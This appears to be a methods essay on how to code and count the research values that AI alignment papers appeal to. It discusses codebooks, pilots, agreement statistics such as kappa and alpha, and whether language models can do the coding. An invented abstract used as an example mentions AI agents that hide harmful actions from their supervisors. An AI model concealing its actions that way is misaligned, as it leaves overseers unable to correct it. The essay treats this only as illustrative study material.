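| Benchmark performance | A good score on a fixed set of tasks | It presents a score, rank or improvement as a merit | It only names the benchmark, or gives a score to show that a problem exists | "Our attack defeats 95 per cent of the benchmark's defences." Label it: the authors present the high score as a success |
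| Scalability | The method keeps working, at bearable cost, with more data, larger models or more capable systems | It claims or shows this, or faults a rival method for lacking it | It only reports that an experiment was large | "We tested a model with 70 billion parameters." Do not label it: one size says nothing about growth |
| Generality | The result holds beyond the models, tasks or people studied | It claims this, or tests it on a different kind of case | It reports success only on new examples of the same task | "Harmful answers fell on three benchmarks." Label it: the number suggests a wider pattern |
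| Rigour | A strong link between the evidence or proof and the claim | It offers a proof, control, repeat test or stated limit as a reason to trust the claim | It gives figures but no reason to trust them | "The method is provably safe if the overseer is honest." Label it: the condition limits the claim to what the proof supports |
| Worst-case safety | Protection under the most damaging conditions | It gives a guarantee, or a test in which someone searches for failures | It reports an average, however good | "No failures occurred in 10,000 random tests." Do not label it: random tests may miss the worst case |
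| Relevance to more capable systems | The work bears on AI that is more capable than today's or than its supervisors | It gives this as a reason why the work matters | It mentions larger models but not greater ability | "A weak model supervises a stronger one." Label it only if the authors treat the pair as a stand-in for people and more capable AI |
| Safety gains separable from capability gains | The work makes a system safer without making it more capable in general | It reports a safety gain with no change in general ability | Safety and general ability improve together | "Training improved both honesty and reasoning." Do not label it unless the authors separate the two effects |

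A paper can appeal to scalability or to relevance to more capable systems without appealing to both. Scalability is a claim about a method, for example that it works on larger models. Relevance to more capable systems is a reason to study a problem, for example that the problem will become urgent once AI outsmarts its supervisors, and a paper can give this reason without proposing a method.

The codebook also needs an "other" label, with space for a note. Without it, coders could record only the seven research values that the researchers thought of in advance. If several notes mention conceptual clarity, for example, it should get its own entry.

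### Trying the rules on an abstract

Before relying on a codebook, the team should test it in a pilot. *Team-Based Analysis of Large-Scale Qualitative Data*, a 2026 tutorial, recommends that at least two people independently read part of the material, usually 10 to 20 per cent, before the team defines its labels. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a qualitative study of Korean psychiatrists, used its pilot to check whether the units of text were too broad or narrow and whether neighbouring labels overlapped.

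A pilot can reveal a missing question as well as a bad rule. Smart and colleagues had assumed that papers on value alignment would discuss human values. After a first reading, they added a question about whether each paper defined those values. A pilot for a study of alignment should include forum posts and theoretical work, or the rules will fit only papers that report experiments.

Here is an invented abstract, with the labels that two coders might give it independently using the draft codebook.

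| Sentence | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI agents sometimes hide harmful actions from the people who supervise them. | None | None |
| 2. We introduce a training method that makes agents report such actions. | Other (novelty) | Other (novelty) |
| 3. On a public benchmark, trained agents report 91 per cent of harmful actions, against 78 per cent with the best earlier method. | Benchmark performance | Benchmark performance |
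| 4. They still report 85 per cent when we search for the prompts most likely to keep them silent. | Worst-case safety | None |
| 5. The reporting rate rises as models grow from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. | Scalability; relevance to more capable systems | Scalability |
| 6. Training leaves the agents' scores on ordinary coding tasks unchanged. | Safety gains separable from capability gains | None |
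| 7. Such reports would matter most with agents that know more than their supervisors. | Relevance to more capable systems | Relevance to more capable systems |

The coders disagree about three sentences. In sentence 4, B took the lower figure as an admission of weakness and overlooked the search for failures, which the rule for worst-case safety explicitly covers. In sentence 5, A assumed that larger models are more capable. That is often true, but the sentence mentions only size, so the exclusion rule applies. Both coders can correct their labels without changing the codebook.

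Sentence 6 is harder to code. A followed the rule as written, since the agents became safer while their coding scores stayed the same. B thought the authors were reassuring readers that the method doesn't lower coding performance, and might have been delighted by higher scores. B's reading seems more natural, and the rule is at fault because it describes an experimental result, while the codebook is meant to record what authors treat as good.

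The new inclusion rule could be: "Label a sentence if the authors present the lack of a capability gain as a merit, or test whether the safety gain is more than a by-product of greater ability." The new exclusion rule would be: "Do not label a claim that the method merely preserves performance on ordinary tasks." Those claims get a new label, "preserved usefulness", which both coders can now apply to sentence 6.

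This small change could greatly affect the results. Under the old rule, every paper that reported no loss of ordinary performance would have counted as evidence that researchers want to avoid advancing AI capabilities. Many of those authors may only have wanted to show that their method was practical.

### Coding the corpus and settling disagreements

After the pilot, at least two people should label the same text without seeing each other's answers. Researchers vary widely in how much they code twice. Jiang and colleagues had two people from their team label all 1,032 sentences, and Smart and colleagues had two of their five coders read each paper. Birhane and colleagues used two coders for 40 per cent of their papers, while McKinlay and colleagues used only one coder. A single coder can still find interesting themes, but readers can't tell whether the frequencies reflect the papers or that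 coder's habits.

If there isn't time to code every paper twice, coders should double-code a random sample from each stratum, because coders who agree about conference abstracts may well disagree about philosophical forum posts.

Coders can go through the text one research value at a time, as Jiang and colleagues did because they found the task difficult. This takes more passes, but coders have to remember only one rule in each. Each question can then be yes-or-no, which may make agreement easier. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate long machine-written texts, trained coders gave the same answer to 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions and 69 per cent of questions with several options, but the difference disappeared after a correction for chance.

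Ideally the coders would not see a paper's authors, venue or citation count. A coder who knows that a paper is famous may look harder for its virtues, which would bias any later comparison between research values and citations. Hiding the authors won't always work, since people in a small field recognize each other's projects.

When two coders disagree, they should first save their original labels, because agreement reached after discussion is weak evidence that the codebook was clear. Then they should find out why they disagreed. If one of them missed a word, as B did in sentence 4, they correct the label. If the rule was at fault, they rewrite it and recode everything they coded under the old version. Birhane and colleagues also recoded their early material, partly because coders' judgement can drift during a long project.

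Some sentences remain ambiguous after all this. "Our method is robust" could refer to a change of dataset or to a determined attacker, and a short abstract may not make clear which. A team can ask a third person to decide, as in the diet study, but that turns a real ambiguity into one person's opinion. Smart and colleagues left some disagreements unresolved and argued that their coders were not interchangeable, since people with different backgrounds may have good reasons to read a paper differently. For a count, one solution is to publish a range that excludes the ambiguous sentences at the lower end and includes them at the upper end.

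### Counting sentences and counting papers

The same labels can produce different rankings depending on how the researchers count them. The invented numbers below show how many sentences in each of five papers appeal to each of three research values.

| Research value | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Paper E | Total sentences | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
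| Benchmark performance | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Generality | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Relevance to more capable systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the five papers contain long discussions of their benchmark scores, while all five contain one sentence about future AI. If you rank values by the number of sentences about each, benchmark performance therefore comes first and relevance to more capable systems comes last. Ranking them by the number of papers that mention each exactly reverses the order.

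Both counts are valid. Counting sentences shows how much of the text authors devote to a research value, but it gives long or repetitive papers more influence on the total. Counting papers weights them equally, so a token remark in one paper's last line counts as much as another paper's main argument. An appeal to future AI could easily be a token remark, especially in an introduction.

As a compromise, McKinlay and colleagues counted a paper towards a theme only if at least 10 per cent of its labelled passages belonged to that theme. In the invented example, only one of Paper A's 12 labels, or about 8 per cent, is for relevance to more capable systems, so the paper would no longer count towards that value. Relevance would then tie with generality at four papers each. McKinlay and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold was arbitrary, but the distribution of themes hardly changed when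 they tried others between 5 and 20 per cent. A study of research values could use and test a threshold in the same way, and publish the counts by sentence and by paper side by side.

The sample design can rule out one of these counts. Jiang and colleagues hand-coded one sentence from each abstract, so their data can be used to estimate how often sentences express a research value, but not how many abstracts contain at least one such sentence.

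Differences between figures can also arise by chance. If half of all alignment papers appeal to generality, a random sample of 100 will usually give a figure between 40 and 60 per cent. With 25 papers from each of four strata, the figure for a single stratum could easily fall between 30 and 70 per cent. A 15-point gap between forum posts and conference papers would then be weak evidence of a real difference, even if the coders had agreed on every label.

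Finally, the researchers have to reread the sentences they coded. Suppose rigour is equally common on the forum and at conferences. Forum authors might mean that they stated their assumptions and answered objections, while conference authors might mean that they repeated an experiment with different random starting points. The codebook would give both the same label, so the researchers would have to read the quotations to see that the two groups admire different things.

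## What do alignment papers treat as good work?

No published study seems to have labeled alignment papers sentence by sentence for research values. The closest work is by Jiang and colleagues, who used their search list to label 226,600 abstracts from across computer science, published between 2013 and 2022. Abstracts in AI-related subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Abstracts in interdisciplinary subfields, including the ethics of computer science, were more likely than those in traditional subfields to mention openness, and less likely to mention simplicity, efficiency or novelty. Alignment research has ties to both AI-related and interdisciplinary subfields, so we can't tell from these results which it resembles.

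A list of values made for computer science might also miss distinctions that matter in alignment. *Research Borderlands* (2025), a study of writing in different research cultures, uses the ten research values of Jiang and colleagues and treats scalability as part of efficiency. A coder following that rule would give the same label to a cheaper way of collecting ratings and to a way of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

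The answer therefore has to come from studies with other aims. The most useful is by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, who asked what papers on value alignment assume about human values. Any conclusion about research values drawn from their figures is an inference, but a reasonable one to attempt, because how researchers simplify a difficult subject gives some indication of what they want from a piece of work.

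### Thirteen questions about 94 papers

Smart and colleagues started from four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) helped establish the method behind RLHF. The other three, from 2021 and 2022, are about language models that assist users: *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. The team sorted the 576 citing papers, from 2016 to 2024, by how often each had been cited and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. They ended up with 94 papers, a number that depended partly on how much time they had.

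Each of the 13 questions had two possible answers, plus "not applicable". Some questions come from philosophy, such as whether there is a single ultimate value, like happiness, or several that can't be reduced to one. The distinction between "thin" and "thick" descriptions comes from anthropology. A thin description of honesty might be a score for truthfulness, while a thick one might explain what honesty means to nurses talking to dying patients and their families.

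| Question | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe human values? | No | 79% |
| Does it treat them as measurable? | Yes | 90% |
| Does it treat them as preferences or as principles? | Preferences | 82% |
| Does it say which group's values count? | No | 91% |
| Does it describe them thinly or thickly? | Thinly | 66% |
| Does it treat them as fixed or changing? | Fixed | 53% |
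| Does it use utility maximization, which means choosing whatever scores highest on a single scale? | Yes | 87% |

Only 9 per cent of the papers based human values on principles, and 3 per cent described them thickly. The figure for thin descriptions is among the least certain, because the coders often disagreed about whether a description was thin.

### Why preferences are attractive

Most of the papers rely on comparisons, in which a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person or another model picks the better one. Researchers often turn these choices into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A as e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). For example, when A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, that probability is about 75 per cent.

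Using such scores for RLHF already settles several of the 13 questions, because the procedure relies on preferences, turns what people care about into numbers, and maximizes a score. Smart and colleagues accept that this makes the 87 per cent figure for utility maximization unsurprising. The figures for measurability, preferences and utility maximization are therefore closer to one finding than to three.

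That finding suggests that alignment researchers prize measurability. They seem to like problems whose outcomes they can score, and preferences turn a vague subject into such a problem. However, the finding does not show that 90 per cent of authors believe human values are measurable. Smart and colleagues defined measurable values as those that researchers can record as data with negligible loss of precision. A researcher could doubt that this is possible and still collect ratings as a rough guide.

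Preferences are measurable, but researchers also have a better reason for using them. McKinlay and colleagues, whose review covers a different set of papers, describe how people struggle to state their goals and values. We might want a self-driving car to drive safely and smoothly, but that is hard to translate into instructions for a machine, and any formula is likely to leave something out. People also struggle to express their values without concrete examples. Choosing between two examples is easier, so preferences may be the best evidence of human values that researchers can get.

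The weakness of this defence is that a comparison records what someone chose but not why. Suppose a medical question has a blunt answer and a gentle one, and half the raters prefer each. The Bradley–Terry model will give the two answers equal scores, as if every rater had been indifferent. The disagreement is missing from the scores, although it may be the most important thing the raters revealed about their values. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes a common assumption behind such methods: preferences are concrete expressions of values, so a machine that follows people's preferences also follows their values.

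Some of the 94 papers make this criticism too. Poddar and colleagues (2024), for example, argue that people's preferences don't come from a single utility function but depend on context that isn't available to the model. They propose a method that learns different preferences for different users. This addresses the disagreement about the medical answer, but it still represents values as preferences that researchers can measure. Even authors who object to the standard method seem to think a good paper should offer a better one.

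### Methods that suit any values

Ninety-one per cent of papers name no group whose values count, which may reflect a preference for generality. The clearest evidence is a sentence that Smart and colleagues quote from a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, who claim that their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and to the user's preferences and society, as long as researchers can supply enough feedback. A coder would label this as an appeal to generality, because Leike and colleagues present serving people with different values through one method as a merit.

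But most of the 91 per cent don't say whose values they mean, which is much harder to interpret. Their authors may think their method works for everyone, may see the question as someone else's job, or may never have considered it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many alignment papers appeal to generality.

Authors who do address the question often leave the choice of values for later or for other people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, offers the most ambitious defence of this. It assumes that researchers need not solve "hard philosophical questions of human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes". In support, one could argue that people who disagree about euthanasia or taxation can still agree that an AI system should not kill them all. Philosophers have also disagreed about ethics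 for thousands of years, and if very capable systems arrive soon, waiting for philosophers to agree could leave us without a safety method when we need one.

This is a good reason to postpone the philosophy if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but a weaker one if the aim is to make an everyday assistant that respects its users' values, because those users will disagree about many of the things they ask it. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* claims only that its procedure aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the researchers and the people who labelled the model's answers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

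Smart and colleagues object that if researchers keep postponing these questions, temporary simplifications will become standard practice. McKinlay and colleagues add that the technical and ethical problems affect each other, so solving them separately may not work. This seems right whenever a supposedly neutral method combines conflicting preferences. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the gentle medical answer, it will get the higher score, and training will push the model to give everyone gentle answers. The researchers have then decided whose values count, even if they didn't mean to. Burns and colleagues could reply that preventing a catastrophe does not involve a 60–40 split, but many alignment papers are about assistants, for which such splits are common.

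If researchers thought good work required representative raters, we would expect them to report who the raters were, or at least how many. Smart and colleagues found that only 29 of the 94 papers gave a number, usually under 100, although one paper had 13,000 raters. They also report that 77 per cent of the papers using human raters did not state how many there were. These figures conflict, because even if all 94 papers had used human raters, a 77 per cent omission rate would mean that at most 22 gave a number. The study's charts combine the answers of all the coders, which may explain the discrepancy.

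Several of the papers that omit the number of raters used preference data collected by other researchers, so they had no raters of their own to count. Reusing data suggests that these teams cared more about having usable data than about whose judgements it contained, though they may have expected readers to look up the original dataset.

### Replacing human raters

Other researchers avoid the problem of choosing raters by using fewer people, or none. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans". Typically, researchers write down criteria such as helpfulness, ask a language model which of two answers meets them better, and use its choices in place of human ratings. Pang and colleagues (2024) go further and describe a new approach in which language models "achieve value alignment by themselves", using simulated social scenes.

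Smart and colleagues found three complaints about human raters in these papers: they are expensive, slow, and unreliable judges of their own preferences. The first two are appeals to efficiency, and they become appeals to scalability when the need for data grows. A laboratory might be able to pay people for 10,000 comparisons but not for 10 million, whereas a model can keep producing them at a much lower cost per comparison. The third complaint concerns the quality of the evidence, so it is closer to an appeal to rigour.

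Researchers also have a reason to replace or assist human raters that has nothing to do with money. If an AI system becomes much better than people at writing software, even patient and well-paid raters may miss a dangerous flaw in its code. A paper that makes this argument appeals to its own relevance to more capable systems. Smart and colleagues name only six papers as examples of the complaints about cost, speed and reliability, and give no percentage. Their evidence shows that some researchers treat scalability as a reason to replace people, but not that most do.

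The case for replacing human raters is stronger than the phrase "alignment without humans" suggests. Cheap methods can make it easier to serve people with different values. Zhou and colleagues (2024), for example, note that people's values differ but that training a new language model from scratch for each person is nearly impossible. They propose steering a large model with small ones, which could make it practical to adapt the large model to different preferences. Researchers can also combine human and machine raters. Miranda and colleagues (2024), whom Smart and colleagues cite for the complaint about unreliability, developed a way to send some comparisons to people and others to a model.

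The main argument against replacing human raters with models is that a model can only apply criteria that researchers give it or that it learned in training. If those criteria are wrong, collecting more verdicts will repeat the mistake. Smart and colleagues worry that people will also lose a way to contest the values built into AI systems. Human raters can disagree with the researchers, although a typical rater only chooses between two answers and has little opportunity to challenge the criteria.

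Many researchers reuse existing criteria. Smart and colleagues found that "helpful, harmless and honest", a trio popularized by the AI company Anthropic, dominated the papers they read. They cite five papers that trained or tested models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and five others that used the trio as a guiding principle. They suggest that a race to solve alignment may be part of the reason. A more ordinary explanation is that using a familiar dataset saves money and makes it easier to compare a new method with earlier ones. Comparability might therefore be one of the field's research values, but ten examples can't show how widely researchers share it.

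### How much did the sample decide?

The study's most serious weakness is its tilt towards learning from human feedback, the subject of all four starting papers. Someone who writes ethical rules in formal logic has little reason to cite those papers, so the sample was bound to contain many papers that treat human values as preferences.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that only half of all papers on value alignment use preferences, but that those papers are five times as likely as the others to enter the sample. Preferences would then appear in 83 per cent of sampled papers, almost exactly the 82 per cent that Smart and colleagues found. Nobody knows the real ratio, so their figure is best read as a description of research that grew out of RLHF. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and do not claim that it is comprehensive, but their discussion of its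 limitations does not mention the starting papers.

The same bias probably raised the figures for measurability and utility maximization, which come from the same procedure. The finding that 79 per cent of papers don't define human values is more robust in one respect, because Smart and colleagues had already removed papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. That should have made definitions more common among the rest. But researchers can use RLHF to train a model without defining human values, so the starting papers may have raised this figure too.

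### A review that searched differently

McKinlay and colleagues provide a partial check, because they searched a database for papers published up to November 2023 instead of following citations. One of their search phrases was "human preference", which gave preferences an advantage here as well, but a second search for virtue ethics and the social contract contributed 31 papers. They coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers, then read 85 in full, choosing those about designing, modelling or building aligned systems. They left out papers on governance and those about a single value, such as fairness.

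McKinlay and colleagues also found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and that many methods were based on utility functions. Blurring these concepts is therefore not confined to papers that cite the four starting points of Smart and colleagues. But McKinlay and colleagues do not report how many papers blurred them, so we can't tell whether the 82 per cent figure would be lower in their sample.

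The two studies seem to conflict in one respect. McKinlay and colleagues report that most of the papers they reviewed based their understanding of human values on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of a fixed set of basic values, such as security and self-direction, that people share across cultures. Smart and colleagues found that most papers offered no definition or description. The selection rules probably explain much of the difference. McKinlay and colleagues included only papers that defined value alignment at least indirectly, although proposing a method could count as a definition. Many of these papers also come from older research on machine ethics, where authors have more reason to discuss what values are.

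Yet McKinlay and colleagues give familiar reasons for the popularity of Schwartz's theory. It has good empirical support, and its structure makes it easy to implement in a machine. They similarly link the popularity of utilitarian approaches to reinforcement learning and utility functions, while most of the papers on duty-based ethics remained theoretical. This is their interpretation of why researchers chose these approaches, but it suggests that researchers prefer accounts of human values they can compute with, even when they don't reduce those values to preferences.

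The papers differ more in how researchers test their methods. McKinlay and colleagues found no reliable set of shared test scenarios. Researchers usually invented a simulation or reused one from their own earlier work. In one simulation, an agent had to learn to throw a rubbish bag towards a bin and not into another agent's path, a problem with an obviously correct answer. Work on language models, by contrast, often relies on shared datasets. Benchmark performance may therefore be a common justification in recent papers on assistants but a rare one in older papers on machine ethics, and a single percentage for all alignment papers would hide this difference.

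McKinlay and colleagues also found few experiments with people. Several studies modelled users' values or preferences, but only two had people examine or interact with a system to assess whether it was aligned.

### Evidence from conference abstracts

A much larger study suggests that this shortage extends well beyond research on human values. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. They found 2,182 papers on AI safety, which they defined as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. About 94 per cent of these relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 per cent of AI ethics papers. Only about 1 per cent of the safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5 per cent of the ethics papers.

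These figures suggest that alignment researchers prize measurability, and they don't depend on papers about RLHF. The largest group of safety papers, about 35 per cent, was on interpretability, which usually doesn't require asking people for their preferences. But Silva and Oduro did not record the methods used in the tens of thousands of other machine learning papers, so their results can't show whether safety researchers rely on automated metrics more than other machine learning researchers do. The study also covers only conference papers, which leaves out much of the field's theoretical work.

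Silva and Oduro's results on harm fit the earlier suggestion that alignment papers would differ from the machine learning papers that Birhane and colleagues read. Of those machine learning papers, 98 per cent mentioned no possible harms, while only 37 per cent of the safety abstracts described no harm. The two studies counted different things, but the gap is very large. Silva and Oduro put more weight on their finding that only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. That contrast depends partly on their coding rule, which did not count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk. An abstract about preventing an AI catastrophe could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people.

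## How much can the coding be trusted, and can software do it?

The percentages in these studies are only as reliable as the labels they are based on. To check the labels, researchers measure how often independent coders agree. High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, but if careful coders often disagree, a percentage may depend on who coded which paper.

### Four measures of agreement

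Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two coders give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders read 100 papers to decide whether each one appeals to performance. Each coder says yes to 90 papers, and they give the same answer for 88, with 84 shared yes answers and 4 shared no answers. Their raw agreement is 88%, but 16 papers received a no from at least one coder, and the two agree on only a quarter of those.

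Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that coders would reach by chance. If each coder said yes to 90 papers at random, both would say yes to about 81 per cent of the papers (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say no to about 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree 82 per cent of the time without reading anything. Kappa is the improvement on chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

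κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each coder had said yes to only 50 papers, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 88 matching answers would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement we would expect if the same labels had been assigned at random, then subtracting the result from 1. In the example it is about 0.34, almost the same as kappa, but alpha also works with more than two coders and when some of them haven't read every paper. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on figures of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between about 0.67 and 0.8.

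PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) assumes that chance agreement on a question with two answers is always one half. This makes it a rescaling of raw agreement, equal to twice the raw agreement minus 1 however lopsided the answers are. In the example, it is 0.76.

Which measure matters depends on the claim. The coding supports well the claim that most papers appeal to performance, since both coders found such an appeal in 84 papers. But the low kappa is a serious problem for claims about the exceptions, such as the claim that papers that don't mention performance tend to be theoretical, because the coders didn't agree on which papers those are.

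### Which findings about human values survive?

Smart and colleagues report that their coders agreed about 85 per cent of the time overall, but the average across the 15 questions in their agreement table is only about 70 per cent, and just three questions reach 85. The average kappa is about 0.27, and no alpha is higher than 0.43. The coders discussed many of their disagreements, so the 85 per cent figure may have been calculated after discussion, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

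The last column below shows roughly how much the disputed papers could change each result. The lower figure counts only papers for which both coders gave the reported answer, and the higher figure adds those for which only one did. This assumes that the reported shares combine both coders' answers.

| Finding about the papers | Reported share | Raw agreement | Mean kappa | Alpha | Possible range |
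|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They treat human values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.541 | 0.269 | 84–96% |
| They use utility maximization | 87% | 84.2% | 0.365 | 0.428 | 79–95% |
| They treat human values as preferences | 82% | 85.5% | 0.467 | 0.373 | 75–89% |
| They don't define human values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.221 | 0.247 | 67–91% |
| They describe human values thinly | 66% | 52.8% | 0.239 | 0.073 | 42–90% |
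| They treat human values as fixed | 53% | 51.0% | 0.133 | 0.204 | 29–78% |

The findings on measurability, utility maximization and preferences hold for this sample. So does the finding that most papers don't define human values, though the 79 per cent figure is less exact than it looks. The coding doesn't support the claims that most papers describe human values thinly and treat them as fixed, because the coders disagreed about nearly half the papers, enough that the majority could be on either side.

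The coders had three possible answers, including "not applicable", so two coders choosing at random would agree about a third of the time, not half. Their 52.8 per cent agreement on thin and thick descriptions is therefore better than guessing. The published PABAK for that question, 0.056, is probably too low, because it comes from the formula for two answers. The formula for three gives about 0.29.

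The question "Which humans' values?" is much like the example with 90 papers. The coders agreed 86.8 per cent of the time, yet the mean kappa is 0.299 and alpha is 0.000. If coders answer 91 per cent of the time that a paper names no group, they will agree about 84 per cent of the time by chance alone. We can be fairly confident that few papers name a group, but not about which ones do. Kappa is probably higher than alpha because it is averaged over four pairs of coders and allows for each coder's habits, while alpha pools all the coders and counts different habits as disagreement.

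The coders often disagreed even on the seemingly factual question of whether a paper gave the number of its human raters. Agreement was 63.7 per cent and kappa only 0.056. Perhaps the coders had different rules for papers that reused other people's data, which could help explain why the study's figures for missing rater numbers conflict.

Smart and colleagues reply that agreement statistics assume coders are interchangeable, which theirs are not, and that they never claimed to have built an objective survey. This is a reasonable defence of close reading, but it makes the percentages harder to justify, because if the coders legitimately differ, assigning the papers to different pairs would have produced different results. Publishing each coder's figures separately would have been more consistent with the reply.

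### Why a ranking can be steadier than its labels

When Birhane and colleagues coded machine learning papers in pairs, the two coders agreed 87.0 per cent of the time, but kappa for the research values in each paper was only 0.45, using a version of kappa designed for texts that can have several labels. Part of the gap probably comes from the long codebook. Most of its 75 labels are absent from any given sentence, so coders can agree on a label simply by both leaving it out.

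Agreement was better on the graded questions about social needs and possible harms, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.79. The coders also largely agreed on how the research values ranked by frequency. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.80.

Coders who disagree about individual papers can still agree on how the values rank. Suppose a lenient coder finds novelty in 80 of 100 papers and openness in 40, while a strict coder finds them in 60 and 20. They disagree about at least 20 papers for each value, but both rank novelty first. Careless mistakes also tend to cancel out in the totals, as when a coder misses novelty in one paper and wrongly finds it in another.

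A high W is strong evidence that performance is far more common than autonomy, which no paper mentioned, but weak evidence about the order of closely ranked values such as efficiency and novelty. With dozens of values to rank, many of the comparisons are easy, so W can be high even if coders disagree about the close ones. Mistakes also won't cancel out if every coder makes the same one, for example by labelling any mention of an earlier paper as praise for building on past work.

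### Word lists and simple classifiers

Double-coding thousands of papers by hand would take years, so researchers have tried to automate it. Jiang and colleagues developed word lists using some of their hand-labelled sentences, tested the lists on sentences they had set aside, and ran them on 226,600 abstracts.

They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that express the research value, and recall is the share of sentences expressing the value that the word list flags. The word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 and beat language models prompted with a few examples on at least five of the ten research values. The models did slightly better on novelty and simplicity.

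A word list could beat a language model because authors rely heavily on conventional phrases, which a list can collect. The result is weak evidence about current models, since the team first presented the work in 2024. The test was also small, at 30 per cent of 1,032 sentences, or about 310, so a research value that appears in one sentence in twenty would have only about 15 examples.

*Research Borderlands*, two of whose researchers had worked with Jiang, uses its own word lists, built from the same labelled sentences. On the test sentences, precision was 0.96 for fairness but only 0.33 for social implications, so two-thirds of the sentences flagged for social implications did not express that value. The social implications list had reached 0.65 on the sentences used to develop it, so it evidently works much less well on new sentences.

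Birhane and colleagues got worse results with simple classifiers, which learned from their labelled sentences which individual words went with each research value. On 300 test sentences, most F1 scores were 0.5 or lower, and the score for "unifying ideas" was zero. The classifiers did well only on research values with an obvious vocabulary, such as accuracy, which papers discuss using words like "accurate" and "errors". The team chose not to use pretrained language models, so these results don't show how well such models would do.

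The classifiers still ranked research values similarly to the human coders, but a method can get the order roughly right and the percentages badly wrong, especially when a single sentence is enough for a paper to count as valuing something. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of sentences as appealing to openness. If the errors are independent, a 30-sentence paper that never appeals to openness would have a 79 per cent chance of being counted as valuing it. Researchers who want to count papers therefore need to test their software on whole papers as well as single sentences.

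### Language models as coders

The newer evidence on language models is more encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen language models and the three authors, all doctoral students, applied the same codebooks. The humans did not discuss hard cases, since that would have given them information the models lacked. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

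Models and humans also tended to disagree about the same texts. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement improved among the humans and between them and the more capable models. This suggests that a lot of disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, so replacing the coders won't remove it. GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks and was also one of the coders, which could have favoured the models, but the main results held when Nakamura and colleagues used the original codebooks from three studies.

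Research values are harder to code than a yes-or-no question because a sentence can express several values, and authors often only imply them. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested a task of similar difficulty. Three trained people and five language models applied 72 labels to messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. The researchers measured the overlap between two coders as the number of labels both used divided by the number either used. Overlap averaged 0.52 between humans but 0.30 between humans and models.

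The models had failed by the usual standard. The researchers then showed an independent education expert pairs of label sets for the same message without revealing who had produced them. When choosing between a human's labels and a model's, the expert preferred the human's 51.5 per cent of the time and the model's 48.5 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The models may have been coding differently rather than badly, although another expert might have made other choices.

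Results varied widely by model and label. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8 per cent of decided cases, but GPT-4o in only 39.8 per cent. For "tiered scaffolding" (adapting support to students' different levels), the expert endorsed 86 per cent of the humans' disputed labels and 27 per cent of the models'. The models did worst when they had to infer a teacher's unstated intention. Coders of alignment papers often have to infer intentions too, for instance when deciding whether authors who report unchanged test scores are praising their method's usefulness.

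Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that a label is right, because models can share mistakes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents, reported a kappa of 0.67 to 0.80 between models, but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and human coders. All three models came from Anthropic, so similar training may have led them to make similar mistakes. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the five models came from three companies, yet even when all five chose the same label, the human coders chose it only 63 per cent of the time.

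Very high agreement figures often come from easier tests. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) found that the best low-cost models matched 97 to 99 per cent of the reference labels on 1,000 artificial social media posts about academic research. But a post received a reference label only if three leading models all agreed on it, so the test left out the ambiguous cases that cause coders most trouble.

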